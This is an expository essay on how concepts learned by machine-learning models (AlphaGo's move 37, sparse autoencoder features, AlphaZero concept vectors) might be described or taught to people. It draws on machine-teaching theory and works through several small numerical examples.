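# Communicating machine-learned concepts to humans without a shared vocabulary

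## Machine-learned concepts and the lack of words for them

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. During training, a model can pick up regularities useful for its task that people have never named. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the insides of models, try to find these regularities and sometimes to teach them to people. One obstacle is that researchers have no words for the unnamed regularities they find.

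The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, four games to one in Seoul. Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, but farther from the edge of the board than players normally put it. A commenter in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* recalls that Michael Redmond, the professional explaining the game live, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere because he assumed someone had entered the move incorrectly. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier and then advised its developers, did not understand the move at first either. According to a press report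 carried by cur.at, after about ten seconds he saw how it fitted the eighteen black stones already on the board.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the chance of move 37 as 1 in 10,000 and calls the move pivotal. Google Arts & Culture explains that the figure was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a player was to choose that move. The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, is less impressed, reporting in *what was so great about move 37* that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before searching ahead, that the evaluation of the position hardly changes around it, and that both players had other moves about as good. On this evidence, "pivotal" looks like an overstatement. The two probabilities do not conflict, because the 25% is KataGo's own preference and the 1 in 10,000 is an estimate about human players.

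The developer does grant that choosing the move takes a feel for how the resulting shapes will serve over the next 50 to 100 moves. In the developer's view, the professionals of 2016 lacked that feel for this kind of position, and probably nobody can usefully put it into words. If professionals judge such positions differently today, the developer expects that they learned to do so mostly by practising with strong programs. This is one informed person's opinion about one move, but it describes the problem well. An expert may come to appreciate a move and still be unable to explain it in a way that would help another player find the next one like it.

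### Activations and concept vectors

AlphaGo chose its moves with neural networks and a search through possible continuations. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds up the results, usually applies a simple function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one input is its activation. In practice, activations are long. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model in which the activation at a single layer has 3,584 numbers.

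Suppose, though, that a layer has only three. It produces the activation (2, 1, 3) for board position A and (4, 2, 0) for position B. A concept vector is another list of the same length, and it marks out a direction in the space of possible activations. To measure how strongly a concept is present, a researcher takes the dot product of the two lists: multiply the matching entries, then add. With the concept vector (0.5, 0, 2) the sums are

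- position A: 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7
- position B: 0.5 × 4 + 0 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2

so position A shows the concept more strongly. The 7 means nothing alone. It becomes informative when the researcher scores many positions and looks at which come out high and which low. The zero in the middle of the vector means that the second number in the activation has no bearing on this concept.

All of this assumes that a network stores a concept as a direction. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call that a strong assumption in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They defend it by pointing out that it has worked for a wide range of concepts in several domains, but accept that they may miss concepts that a network stores in another form.

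Researchers start with a name when they look for a familiar concept. In chess, for example, a researcher collects positions in which the king is in danger and positions in which it is safe, then looks for a vector that gives the dangerous ones higher scores. Methods that look for unfamiliar concepts return an unnamed vector, which is a list of numbers that ranks inputs. The researcher must then work out what the highest-ranked inputs have in common.

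### What a concept is, and who has it

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". The knowledge must be useful, which in machine learning means that it helps solve a task, and the unit must be minimal, with irrelevant information removed. In their example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out the beaks on birds, and can teach it to another person or to an AI system. They can therefore test a concept by teaching it to another agent and checking whether that agent gets better at a task.

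This definition does not require a concept to have a word for it. Other definitions are in use, including one that limits concepts to high-level features that humans can understand, which rules out concepts beyond human understanding. The definition by transfer leaves the existence of such concepts open to experiment, since one can test whether a student has improved without anybody naming what the student learned.

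Schut and colleagues use H for human knowledge, including people's concepts and the abilities those concepts give them, and M for the machine equivalent. The overlap is shared knowledge, H minus M is unique to people, and M minus H is unique to machines. A concept in M minus H is called a machine-unique concept, and it can be a new idea or a new connection between old ones. In their view, most interpretability research has tried to force all of M into the overlap, with limited success.

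H is less clearly bounded than the diagram suggests, because an amateur's H is smaller than a professional's and everyone's can grow. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly for this reason, since centuries of play and writing give a fairly well-bounded estimate of what people know about it. They also offer move 37 as a prominent example of M minus H. According to the KataGo developer, however, the judgement behind the move lies on a continuum with the intuition of top professionals. If so, the move is a weaker example than its fame suggests. A single surprising move also cannot establish that a concept lies behind it. That would require other positions where the same idea applies, and a learner who does better at them because they have learned the idea.

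Superhuman skill alone does not prove that M minus H, the set of concepts that machines have and people lack, contains anything. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people lack. A program whose whole advantage came from computing power would have no new concepts to teach people.

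### Labels in existing words

Researchers who find directions inside a language model usually give each one a short label in plain English. They often get the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large set. Kim and colleagues used one with 16,384 features for activations of 3,584 numbers each. Each feature has its own direction, which makes it a candidate concept vector, and typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on any one input.

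Labelling 16,384 features by hand would be tedious, so researchers use language models to do it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) first run a large body of text through the model being studied and record where each feature is active. They then show another language model 40 short snippets in which the feature was active, with the relevant words highlighted, and ask it to describe the pattern. Finally, a scoring model uses only the description to predict which snippets in a new set activate the feature. One feature was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and then mentions returns and reversals.

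The label depends on which snippets are shown. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the strongest examples, the labels were specific but often failed to cover weaker cases. Sampling evenly across strong and weak activations could make the labels too broad to be informative.

A label can also be accurate without identifying a specific feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small language models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". Some of the experts' notes record differences between these features, such as one that responded in algebra and another that responded in scientific and coding text. McCann calculated that knowing a feature's label leaves, on average, as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features.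 The count of 101 is probably due in part to the large share of grammatical features in the collection. People wrote these labels, so the figures do not directly measure how often automated labels are shared. McCann expects automated labels to be shared at least as often, but did not test this.

Kim and colleagues describe a neater case. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another was active on "state". Each label looked right until an expert compared the two features and saw that the first covered every "sta" word except "state". No English speaker would think to make that exception, and a label like "words beginning with sta" hides it.

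Similar gaps turn up when researchers test a feature on new text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores and had a language model write new passages resembling the ones that activated each feature. For 82 of the features (about 6%), at least half of the new passages produced no activation. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine examples, which suggests that a poor resemblance to the originals does not explain most of the failures. Most features did well, but someone who relies on a label such as "harmful requests" to monitor a model would want to know whether the feature behind it often misses relevant text.

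Such failures do not by themselves show that models hold concepts people lack. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the three experts' judgements put 45 to 51% of the features in the category "well explained" and another 43 to 46% in a category for features with no coherent pattern, which the researchers attribute to the autoencoder. These numbers are rough, because each expert judged only about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier that did poorly when checked extended the judgements to the rest. The researchers may well be right about most of the second group, but a person who looks at twenty snippets and sees no pattern can't tell whether the feature is incoherent or follows a pattern that people have no concept for.

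### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, conclude that better labels in ordinary English will not be enough. Kim also worked on the chess study by Schut and colleagues.

Hewitt and colleagues openly take as a premise that humans and machines have differing concepts. The premise covers more than the concepts that machines have and humans lack (M minus H), because they expect that even concepts that seem shared, such as sentiment or good code, would turn out on inspection to differ. These differences might shrink as models improve, since models already write far more like people than they used to. Hewitt and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will instead widen the gap, because by definition people do not yet know how to do what those systems do. But a gap in ability can come from computing power alone,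 without any missing concept. The chess experiments support the premise better, at least for one program and one game.

If the premise holds, understanding a model becomes a problem of communication, and existing words make that communication harder. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues worry that this name feeds confirmation bias, because people already want to find human-like things in networks, and a reader who sees "sentiment" assumes everything the word means between people. They would write "sentiment" with a small M beside it, as a reminder that this is the machine's version and that nobody has yet worked out how it differs from the human one. The "sta" feature is an example of how odd such differences can be.

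A useful word for a machine-learned concept has to leave out detail without becoming too general. Researchers already have a complete and exact description of any network they can run, namely its full computation, but it does not give them understanding. The remark that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, will give up material for a better position is true but too general to help anyone predict or control its play. Words that last in a language fall between these extremes, because they have to be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to be informative. "Doomscroll" is fairly precise and "vibe" is vague, and both have lasted. Hewitt and colleagues infer that trying to coin usable words would push researchers towards descriptions at a useful level of detail. A word also combines with other words, so a person who has one for the model's idea of a good answer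 can ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short.

People often extend their knowledge by combining familiar words into a longer description instead of inventing a term, so perhaps a machine's concept needs only a careful paragraph. Researchers are still working on this approach. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a system for describing features in ordinary language, instructs the model that vets its descriptions to be wary of vague ones like "things" or "important words". Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may exist for any concept, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. They argue that a single word is still more useful, because without the word "house" people would have to describe a house each time and could not form "houseboat".

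That is a real drawback, but it only supports "can't discuss efficiently", a much weaker claim than the "can't understand" of the paper's title. The objection, however, assumes that somebody can write the paragraph. English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, one of the paper's own examples, but a few lines about warmth and company give an English speaker a fair idea of it. If the KataGo developer is right, even that may not be possible for the judgement behind move 37. Schut and colleagues found a similar problem with AlphaZero. They describe one of its concepts as, roughly, manoeuvres of pieces across the whole board, and warn that it is hard to label these concepts without oversimplifying them. For concepts like these, a new word would not supply what the paragraph lacks. Hewitt and colleagues themselves say that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

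When a concept has no word, researchers have either taught it through examples or coined a word for it. Schut and colleagues extracted concept vectors from AlphaZero, turned them into chess puzzles and gave the puzzles to grandmasters. They write that strong players can pick up a concept from well-chosen positions, though other fields may need new language. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model and train only the list of numbers that represents it. A person can then use the word in an ordinary sentence and study the model's replies, but still has to learn what the word means, partly from examples of what the model does with it. Any handful of examples has many things in common, and the learner has to find the one that matters.

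## What examples alone can teach, according to theory

Philosophers call teaching a word by pointing at examples "ostension". W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known illustration of its difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean a rabbit's attached parts, or a brief stage in its life. Pointing at more rabbits does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

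Nelson Goodman's example, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns cases that nobody has seen yet. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald that nobody examines before that date cannot be both. This is the more serious problem for teaching a machine's concept, because a student who has the wrong reading of a chess concept will fail on new positions where the two readings favour different moves. If the readings favour the same move in every position, a student with the "wrong" one still solves every new puzzle, and has learned the concept by the test that Schut and colleagues propose.

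Examples alone don't tell a learner how to label new cases. Suppose a teacher labels five of 20 chess positions as showing or not showing a concept. The other 15 can be labelled in 2^15 = 32,768 ways, each of which gives a concept that fits the five examples. Exactly half of these concepts include any given unlabelled position, so a learner who considers them all equally likely has learned nothing about that position. To generalise from the five examples, a learner must already favour some concepts over others.

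### How many examples a teacher needs

Machine teaching is the study of which examples a teacher should choose so that a given learner reaches a given concept. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with machine learning, which starts from data and looks for a model, whereas the teacher already has the model and looks for the data. The paper allows for a teacher who knows everything about how a concept behaves but can't write it down in a form the learner could use. A researcher with a concept vector is in roughly that position, because they can score any input but have no definition to give.

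Their opening example is a threshold. A whole-number version might use 1,000 stones, arranged by weight, and the concept "heavy enough". The lightest stone is not heavy enough and the heaviest is, so the threshold falls in one of the 999 gaps between neighboring stones.

- A teacher who knows that the line falls just below stone 637 shows stone 636 with the label "no" and stone 637 with the label "yes". Two examples settle the matter.
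- A learner who picks the questions starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time. Ten questions are enough, because 2^10 = 1,024.
- A learner who receives random stones has to wait until both 636 and 637 have turned up. If stones can repeat, the first of the pair takes 500 draws on average and the other takes 1,000 more, which makes 1,500.

Zhu and colleagues replace the stones with a continuous line and require an error of at most 0.001. A teacher then needs 2 examples, a learner who asks questions needs around 10 questions, and a learner given random examples needs on the order of 1,000. Requiring more precision raises the last two numbers, but the teacher still needs only 2 examples. Zhu (2013) explains in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* that a learner who asks questions must explore to find the boundary, while a teacher can guide the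 learner to it.

The two examples suffice only because the learner already knows that the concept is a threshold. If any collection of stones could be the concept, the teacher would have to show all 1,000. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, made this dependence exact. Let C be the set of concepts that the learner considers possible. A teaching sequence for a concept c is a list of labelled examples that fits c and no other concept in C. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever concept in C is hardest to teach:

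TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over teaching sequences T for c of |T|)

The sequence must work for every learner who discards concepts that conflict with the examples. Goldman and Kearns set this requirement to prevent collusion, such as the teacher and learner agreeing that showing stone 12 means "concept number 12" whatever its label.

One of their constructions, told here with mushrooms, shows that the number of examples a teacher needs depends on which other concepts the learner considers possible. Among 100 mushrooms, either all are edible or exactly one is poisonous. If number 40 is poisonous, the teacher only has to show number 40. If all are edible, the teacher has to show all 100, because any mushroom left out could be the poisonous one. The teaching dimension, which is the number of examples needed for the hardest concept, is therefore 100. If the learner knows from the start that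 one mushroom is poisonous, it drops to 1. "All edible" is a very simple concept, but it takes 100 examples to teach because the learner has 100 close alternatives in mind.

Goldman and Kearns assume a learner who keeps every concept that fits the examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) points out that most modern learning programs settle on one. A teacher who knows how the program chooses can select examples accordingly. A support vector machine, for example, separates two classes of points with the flat boundary that stays as far as possible from both. Zhu and colleagues show that a teacher can convey any such boundary with two points that are mirror images across it, however many dimensions the space has. A concept vector with a cut-off score defines this kind of boundary in a layer's activations. In principle, two examples could therefore teach the concept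 to a support vector machine that works on the same activations, even if each activation has thousands of numbers. But a person doesn't have those activations, and there may be no real inputs that produce the ones the teacher needs.

A teacher who is slightly wrong about the learner can choose an example that teaches the wrong concept. In a case described by Zhu and colleagues, the concept is the slope of a line through zero, and its true value is 1. From one point (x, y), the learner estimates the slope as xy / (x² + λ), where λ is a positive number that pulls the estimate towards zero. The teacher believes that λ is 1. The accurate point (1, 1) would then give an estimate of 1/2, so the teacher exaggerates and shows (1, 2), which gives 2/2 = 1. If λ is really 2, the learner gets 2/3, and the teacher should have shown (1, 3). The best example for a biased learner may therefore be inaccurate,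 and how far to exaggerate depends on the bias.

### Learners who allow for the teacher's choice

The learners so far have taken each example at face value. People often know that somebody is trying to teach them, and can ask why the teacher chose this example and not another. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two formulas, in which h is a concept and d is the set of examples:

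P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′), summed over all concepts h′

In the first formula, the teacher tends to pick examples that would lead the learner to believe in the right concept, and the exponent α sets how strong this tendency is. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among examples that fit the concept. Shafto and colleagues use 1 throughout. The second formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, and P(h) is how plausible the learner found the concept before the lesson. Each formula depends on the other, so one way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random and apply the two formulas in turn until the numbers stop changing.

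Suppose a learner knows the concept is either "squares" or "rectangles" and finds both equally plausible. The teacher has two cards, one with a square and one with an oblong, and may show one that fits the concept. The teacher shows the square, which fits both concepts because squares are rectangles. But a teacher who meant "rectangles" could have shown the oblong, so the learner has some reason to favor "squares".

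| How the learner thinks somebody picked the card | Probability of "squares" |
|---|---|
| At random from both cards, then labelled it | 1/2 |
| At random from the cards that fit the concept | 2/3 |
| To help a learner who reasons as in the row above | 4/5 |
| To help a learner who reasons as in the row above | 6/7 |
| After endless rounds of this | 1 |

The probability of "squares" after seeing the square rises from 2/3 to 4/5 as follows. A learner in the second row would give "rectangles" a probability of 1/3 after seeing the square and 1 after seeing the oblong. A teacher of "rectangles" therefore shows the two cards in the ratio 1/3 to 1, so the square appears a quarter of the time. A teacher of "squares" always shows the square. When the learner sees the square, they compare 1 with 1/4 and give "squares" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5.

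Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which 18 students taught the position of a rectangle on a board by marking points inside or outside it. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points they marked inside the rectangle lay in its corners, and 97% of those outside lay in the band nearest its edge. Both results agree with the model. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people who taught text-matching rules by giving example strings also chose their examples far from randomly, and the examples came in clusters that could make learning much easier.

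People were less consistent as learners. When both points were inside the rectangle, learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with them near the corners, as the model predicts. When one point was inside and one outside, only learners who had first played the teacher did so, and those who had only been learners showed the opposite tendency. Shafto and colleagues suggest that it is hard to reason about what the teacher expects the learner to think, and that practice as a teacher provides a shortcut.

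All of this extra inference depends on the examples having been chosen carefully. In another of their experiments, 84 people saw three lines that belonged to a category and rated whether lines of other lengths belonged too. Those who were told that a teacher had picked the lines drew narrower limits than those who were told that the lines were a random sample. People who saw a random sample but believed a teacher had picked it drew the narrowest limits. A chess player who receives puzzles "chosen to teach a concept" could make the same mistake. If the researcher picked the puzzles only because they score high on a concept vector, the player may be wrong to infer anything from the kinds of position that are missing.

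### Prototypes and near-misses

Suppose the teacher of "heavy enough" shows the five heaviest stones. They clearly fit the concept, but the minimum weight could be almost anything below theirs. The stones may also share an irrelevant property, such as being granite, which the learner can't rule out as part of the concept. Paulo and colleagues had a similar problem when they labelled features from their strongest examples alone and got labels that missed the weaker cases.

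People who teach a graded category seem to choose examples that show its spread as well as its centre. Before the experiment with three lines, Shafto and colleagues gave 28 students 27 lines of varying length and asked each student to choose three that would teach somebody the category. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line. Three medium lines would have been more typical, but a learner could have inferred little from them about where the category ends.

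Kim, Khanna and Koyejo used a similar idea in their MMD-critic method, described in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016). The method first picks prototypes, which here means a small set whose overall spread resembles that of the whole collection as closely as possible. It then picks items, called criticisms, from places where the resemblance is poor. For a collection of handwritten sevens, the prototypes would be ordinary sevens and the criticisms might include one with an unusual slant. The criticisms show the learner that not all sevens look ordinary, but because they are still sevens, they do not show where sevens stop and ones begin.

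To learn which details of a concept matter, the learner needs a near-miss, an example that falls just outside the concept. The computer scientist Patrick Winston used near-misses around 1970 to teach a program what an arch is. Two upright blocks with a third across the top make an arch, but not if the uprights touch. Since only that detail has changed, the program can conclude that the gap matters. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, published a set of puzzles in the 1960s that also rely on contrast. Each shows six pictures on the left that follow a rule and six on the right that break it, and the solver has to state the rule. The six on the left usually have several things in common, and the six on the right eliminate most of them.

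Somebody who cannot tell stone 636 from stone 637 by hand learns nothing from a near-miss pair, and may mix up the labels. In an earlier experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, which Shafto and colleagues reanalysed, people teaching categories whose neighbouring members were hard to tell apart preferred positive examples well away from the boundary. When Shafto and colleagues added noise to the learner's perception, their model produced a broadly similar pattern. Showing clear cases before borderline ones may also help, since Zhu and colleagues report that this order gives one simple type of learning program much better guarantees of fast learning. It is reasonable to start with prototypes when people find a concept hard to perceive, but prototypes alone do not teach them where the boundary is.

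### When teacher and learner judge similarity differently

A prototype is meant to represent the cases that resemble it. This works if teacher and learner agree on which cases those are. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when teacher and learner disagree.

In their simulations, each item is a cell on a square grid, and nearby cells are similar. The student and the teacher each have a map of the same items. The teacher finds the centre of each category on its own map and reveals the label of one item there. The student then gives every other item the label of the nearest revealed item on its own map. To make the maps differ, the researchers swap cells on the teacher's map. They measure representational alignment as the correlation between distances on the two maps over all pairs of items, so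 identical maps score 1.

When teachers made labelling errors at the same rate, students did better with a more closely aligned teacher, as long as that rate was not too high. Some students also learned more from a teacher who made more mistakes but shared their map than from an accurate teacher who did not.

Sucholutsky and colleagues then gave the task to 480 people, 20 in each of 24 conditions. Half of the conditions used a blank 6-by-6 grid, and half used a 7-by-7 grid of dinosaur drawings arranged by features such as neck length. The categories were either the grid's quadrants or its columns. Each participant saw one labelled item per category and labelled the rest. A 0.1 increase in alignment was associated with a rise in accuracy of 2.1 percentage points on the blank grid and 1.4 on the dinosaur grid.

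The direction is plausible, but the evidence is weak. On the blank grid, the correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.91 for quadrants and 0.59 for columns. With the dinosaurs, it was 0.52 for quadrants and 0.86 for columns. Each correlation was calculated from only six averages, one for each level of alignment, and only the 0.91 and the 0.86 are statistically significant by the usual standard. The evidence for a trade-off between a teacher's alignment and accuracy is even weaker for people. Sucholutsky and colleagues report that a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 gave similar results to one with 40% errors and an alignment of 0.8. But every participant had a teacher with correct labels. The researchers simulated the errors afterwards by randomly altering the true labels and marking the same answers again, so the study didn't test how people react to a teacher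 who is often wrong.

The columns also exposed a fault in the model of the student. Several participants did not go by the nearest labelled item but filled the grid with various tile patterns. Sucholutsky and colleagues think that people strongly expect categories not to be shaped like columns. If so, even a teacher with the same map as the participants would have chosen examples for a student who reasons differently from them.

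### Concepts foreign to the learner

In these experiments the categories formed neat blocks or columns on the participant's own grid, and the teacher had the scrambled map. A machine-unique concept would probably be compact in the machine's activations but scattered across a person's own map of what is similar. Suppose that four categories of nine cells each were scattered at random over the student's 6 by 6 grid, and that one example per category was chosen using the teacher's map. A student who labelled each of the remaining 32 cells by its nearest example would on average get a quarter of them right, no better than guessing. More examples would help mainly by leaving fewer cells to guess. The student would be memorising answers, which would not help on a new grid.

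By Bayes' rule, the outlook is better for a concept that the learner can conceive of but finds far-fetched. Suppose the learner finds a familiar concept 1,000 times as plausible as the foreign one, and the foreign one covers half of the familiar one's cases and no others. If the learner assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the concept being taught, each example doubles the odds in favour of the foreign concept, so the two are about equally plausible after ten. Examples that fit both concepts never favour the foreign one if it is not narrower. A single near-miss that the familiar concept wrongly includes would rule that concept out for a learner who fully trusts the label. A learner who thinks that one label in 20 is wrong would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 for each near-miss, so three would more than overcome the initial 1,000-to-1 odds. In theory, the case for using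 near-misses is therefore strongest for the concepts that the learner is least inclined to consider.

If the foreign concept is missing from the learner's list of possible concepts, no examples can teach it, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. The theory treats this list as fixed, and Sucholutsky and colleagues likewise keep the student's map fixed, though they acknowledge that real students may change theirs. This probably understates what people can learn, because they can build new concepts from old ones while they study. A chess player may be able to learn a machine-unique concept that connects familiar ideas in a new way, even if the player would never have listed it beforehand.

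Other assumptions make the learner more capable than a person. The learner in Goldman and Kearns's model never forgets an example or overlooks a contradiction, and the order of the examples does not affect what it learns. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2018 that most models of teaching put no limit on the student's memory or computing power, although people forget and are sensitive to order.

The assumptions about the teacher are at least as doubtful. To choose a good near-miss, a teacher has to know both where the concept ends and which wrong idea the learner has. A researcher can rank chess positions by a concept vector without knowing either. Zhu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for when the teacher doesn't fully know the learner. The teacher shows a few examples, asks the learner to predict the answer for a new one, and uses the reply to revise its estimate of how the learner thinks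 before choosing the next example.

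## Extracting concepts from AlphaZero and turning them into chess puzzles

Machine teaching starts with a teacher who already has the concept, but Schut and colleagues first had to find a concept to teach. They looked in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. DeepMind gave the program the rules but no human games, so it arrived independently at anything its play has in common with human chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's activations. None of these correspondences existed at the start of training.

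That earlier work began with concepts people could name and examined only the neural network. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts without names and to include AlphaZero's look-ahead search, because the network and the search together decide the move.

### The network and the search

AlphaZero's network receives a chess position as 7,616 numbers and produces two outputs, the policy and the value. The policy assigns a probability to each possible move, giving an initial ranking. The value estimates how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network produces both in a single pass, without trying out any moves.

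The looking ahead is done by Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves, replies, replies to those, and so on. It grows the tree in rounds. In each round it walks down from the root, and at every position along the way it takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.

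Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times, with c set to 1.5. The network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1. The search has tried A 70 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B 10 times, with an average value of 0.30.

- move A: 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/71 ≈ 0.23
- move B: 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10/11 ≈ 0.44

AlphaZero tries B in the next round. If B keeps doing well, it will overtake A in visits, and AlphaZero will play it, since it normally plays the most-visited move. A researcher who looked only at the network's first preferences would have expected it to play A.

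Schut and colleagues need to know how often the search visited each move and how good it estimated each move to be. From these they can identify the line of play that AlphaZero rates best for both sides, and other lines that it examined and rated lower.

### Positions on which two versions disagree

Most positions in a chess game would be useless for finding something new, because any strong player knows what to do in them. Schut and colleagues therefore took two versions of AlphaZero from different points in its training, with Elo chess ratings 75 points apart, and kept only the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves.

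A gap of 75 Elo points is modest. Under the usual formula, the stronger side's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−75/400)), or about 0.61 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A footnote in the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives 0.68, which looks like a mistake. Both versions of AlphaZero are far stronger than any person, so it learned whatever separates them late in training.

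AlphaZero taught itself chess, so it may learn late in training an idea that human players worked out a century ago. Schut and colleagues therefore score each concept for novelty at a later stage. Two versions of AlphaZero can also disagree because both moves are about equally good, and then there is nothing to learn from the disagreement. The next step removes some of those cases.

### Comparing the chosen line with worse ones

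In their 2025 paper, Schut and colleagues distinguish static concepts, which are present in a single position, from dynamic ones, which appear only over a sequence of positions. "White has a bishop" is static. Regrouping the pieces for an attack on the other side of the board is dynamic, because no single position along the way contains the whole idea. They look for new concepts only among the dynamic ones and use static ones to check that the method works.

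The researchers assume that AlphaZero's best line follows a plan motivated by at least one concept. They compare this line with one from the same search that AlphaZero rated lower. The preference has three possible explanations. The plan may be active, meaning that the better line increases something, such as the activity of the pieces. It may be preventive ("prophylactic" in chess terms), meaning that the better line avoids increasing something that the worse line would increase, for example by not losing a piece. Or the choice may have been arbitrary. To exclude such cases, the researchers ignore pairs of lines with similar value estimates and visit counts.

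For each remaining pair they run both lines through the network and record the activations of one layer at every step. Write z⁺ for the activations along the better line and z⁻ for those along the worse one. For an active plan, the concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t up to T

T is the length of the line. The dot product measures how strongly the concept is present, as with board positions A and B earlier. The L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small tends to set most entries to exactly zero, which is how the researchers implement their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. If the concept matters only to the player carrying out the plan, the researchers use every second step of the line.

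As written, the problem has a useless solution, which is to set every entry of v to zero. Both sides of each inequality are then zero, which satisfies "at least as high", and no vector has a smaller norm. The usual remedies are to require the better line to score higher by a fixed margin or to fix the length of v. Schut and colleagues must have done something similar to get the vectors they report, but they give neither a margin nor a normalisation in the 2025 article. In the appendix of the 2023 preprint, they name only the software they used to solve the problem, CVXPY, so anyone reproducing the work would have to choose a remedy themselves.

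A small case shows what a margin does. Let the layer have three numbers and the lines two steps, and require the better line to score at least 1 higher at each step. Subtracting the worse line's activations from the better line's gives (2, 0, 1) at the first step and (2, −1, 0) at the second. The vector must satisfy

- 2v₁ + v₃ ≥ 1
- 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1

The solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0.5, 0, 0), which meets both conditions exactly and has a norm of 0.5. The vector (0, −1, 1) also meets them, but its norm is 2. The first number in the layer is enough to account for both steps, so the other two get a weight of zero. Minimising ordinary length instead would give about (0.44, −0.11, 0.11), which is slightly shorter but uses all three numbers. Changing the margin changes the vector's length but not its direction, so a margin of 2 gives (1, 0, 0).

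For a preventive plan the inequality is reversed, and the solution in the small case becomes (−0.5, 0, 0). In general, reversing all the inequalities flips the sign of every entry and changes nothing else, so we can't tell from one pair of lines whether a plan is active or preventive. "Gains room for the pieces" and "avoids getting cramped" lie on the same axis in the activations with opposite signs, and somebody has to decide which sign counts as the presence of the concept.

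### Why a solution proves little by itself

Two lines of a dozen moves differ in many ways, and most of the differences have nothing to do with the plan. To narrow down the possibilities, Schut and colleagues bring in further inferior lines that leave the best line later on. One worse line may branch off at the starting position, another after the first move of the best line, another after the second. They stop five steps before the end so that there is always enough of a line left to compare. (Before a branch the two lines are identical, so a margin could only apply after it.)

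Suppose the best line is 12 steps long and one worse line leaves it at each of the permitted points, from step 0 to step 7. The first worse line gives 12 comparisons, the next 11, and so on down to 5, for a total of 68. Each comparison is a condition that the vector must meet. Layer 19, which the researchers used most, has 16,384 numbers, and the vector has one entry for each. With so many entries to adjust and only 68 conditions to meet, a suitable vector nearly always exists. There is also always a best solution with no more nonzero entries than conditions, so at least 16,316 of the entries could be zero.

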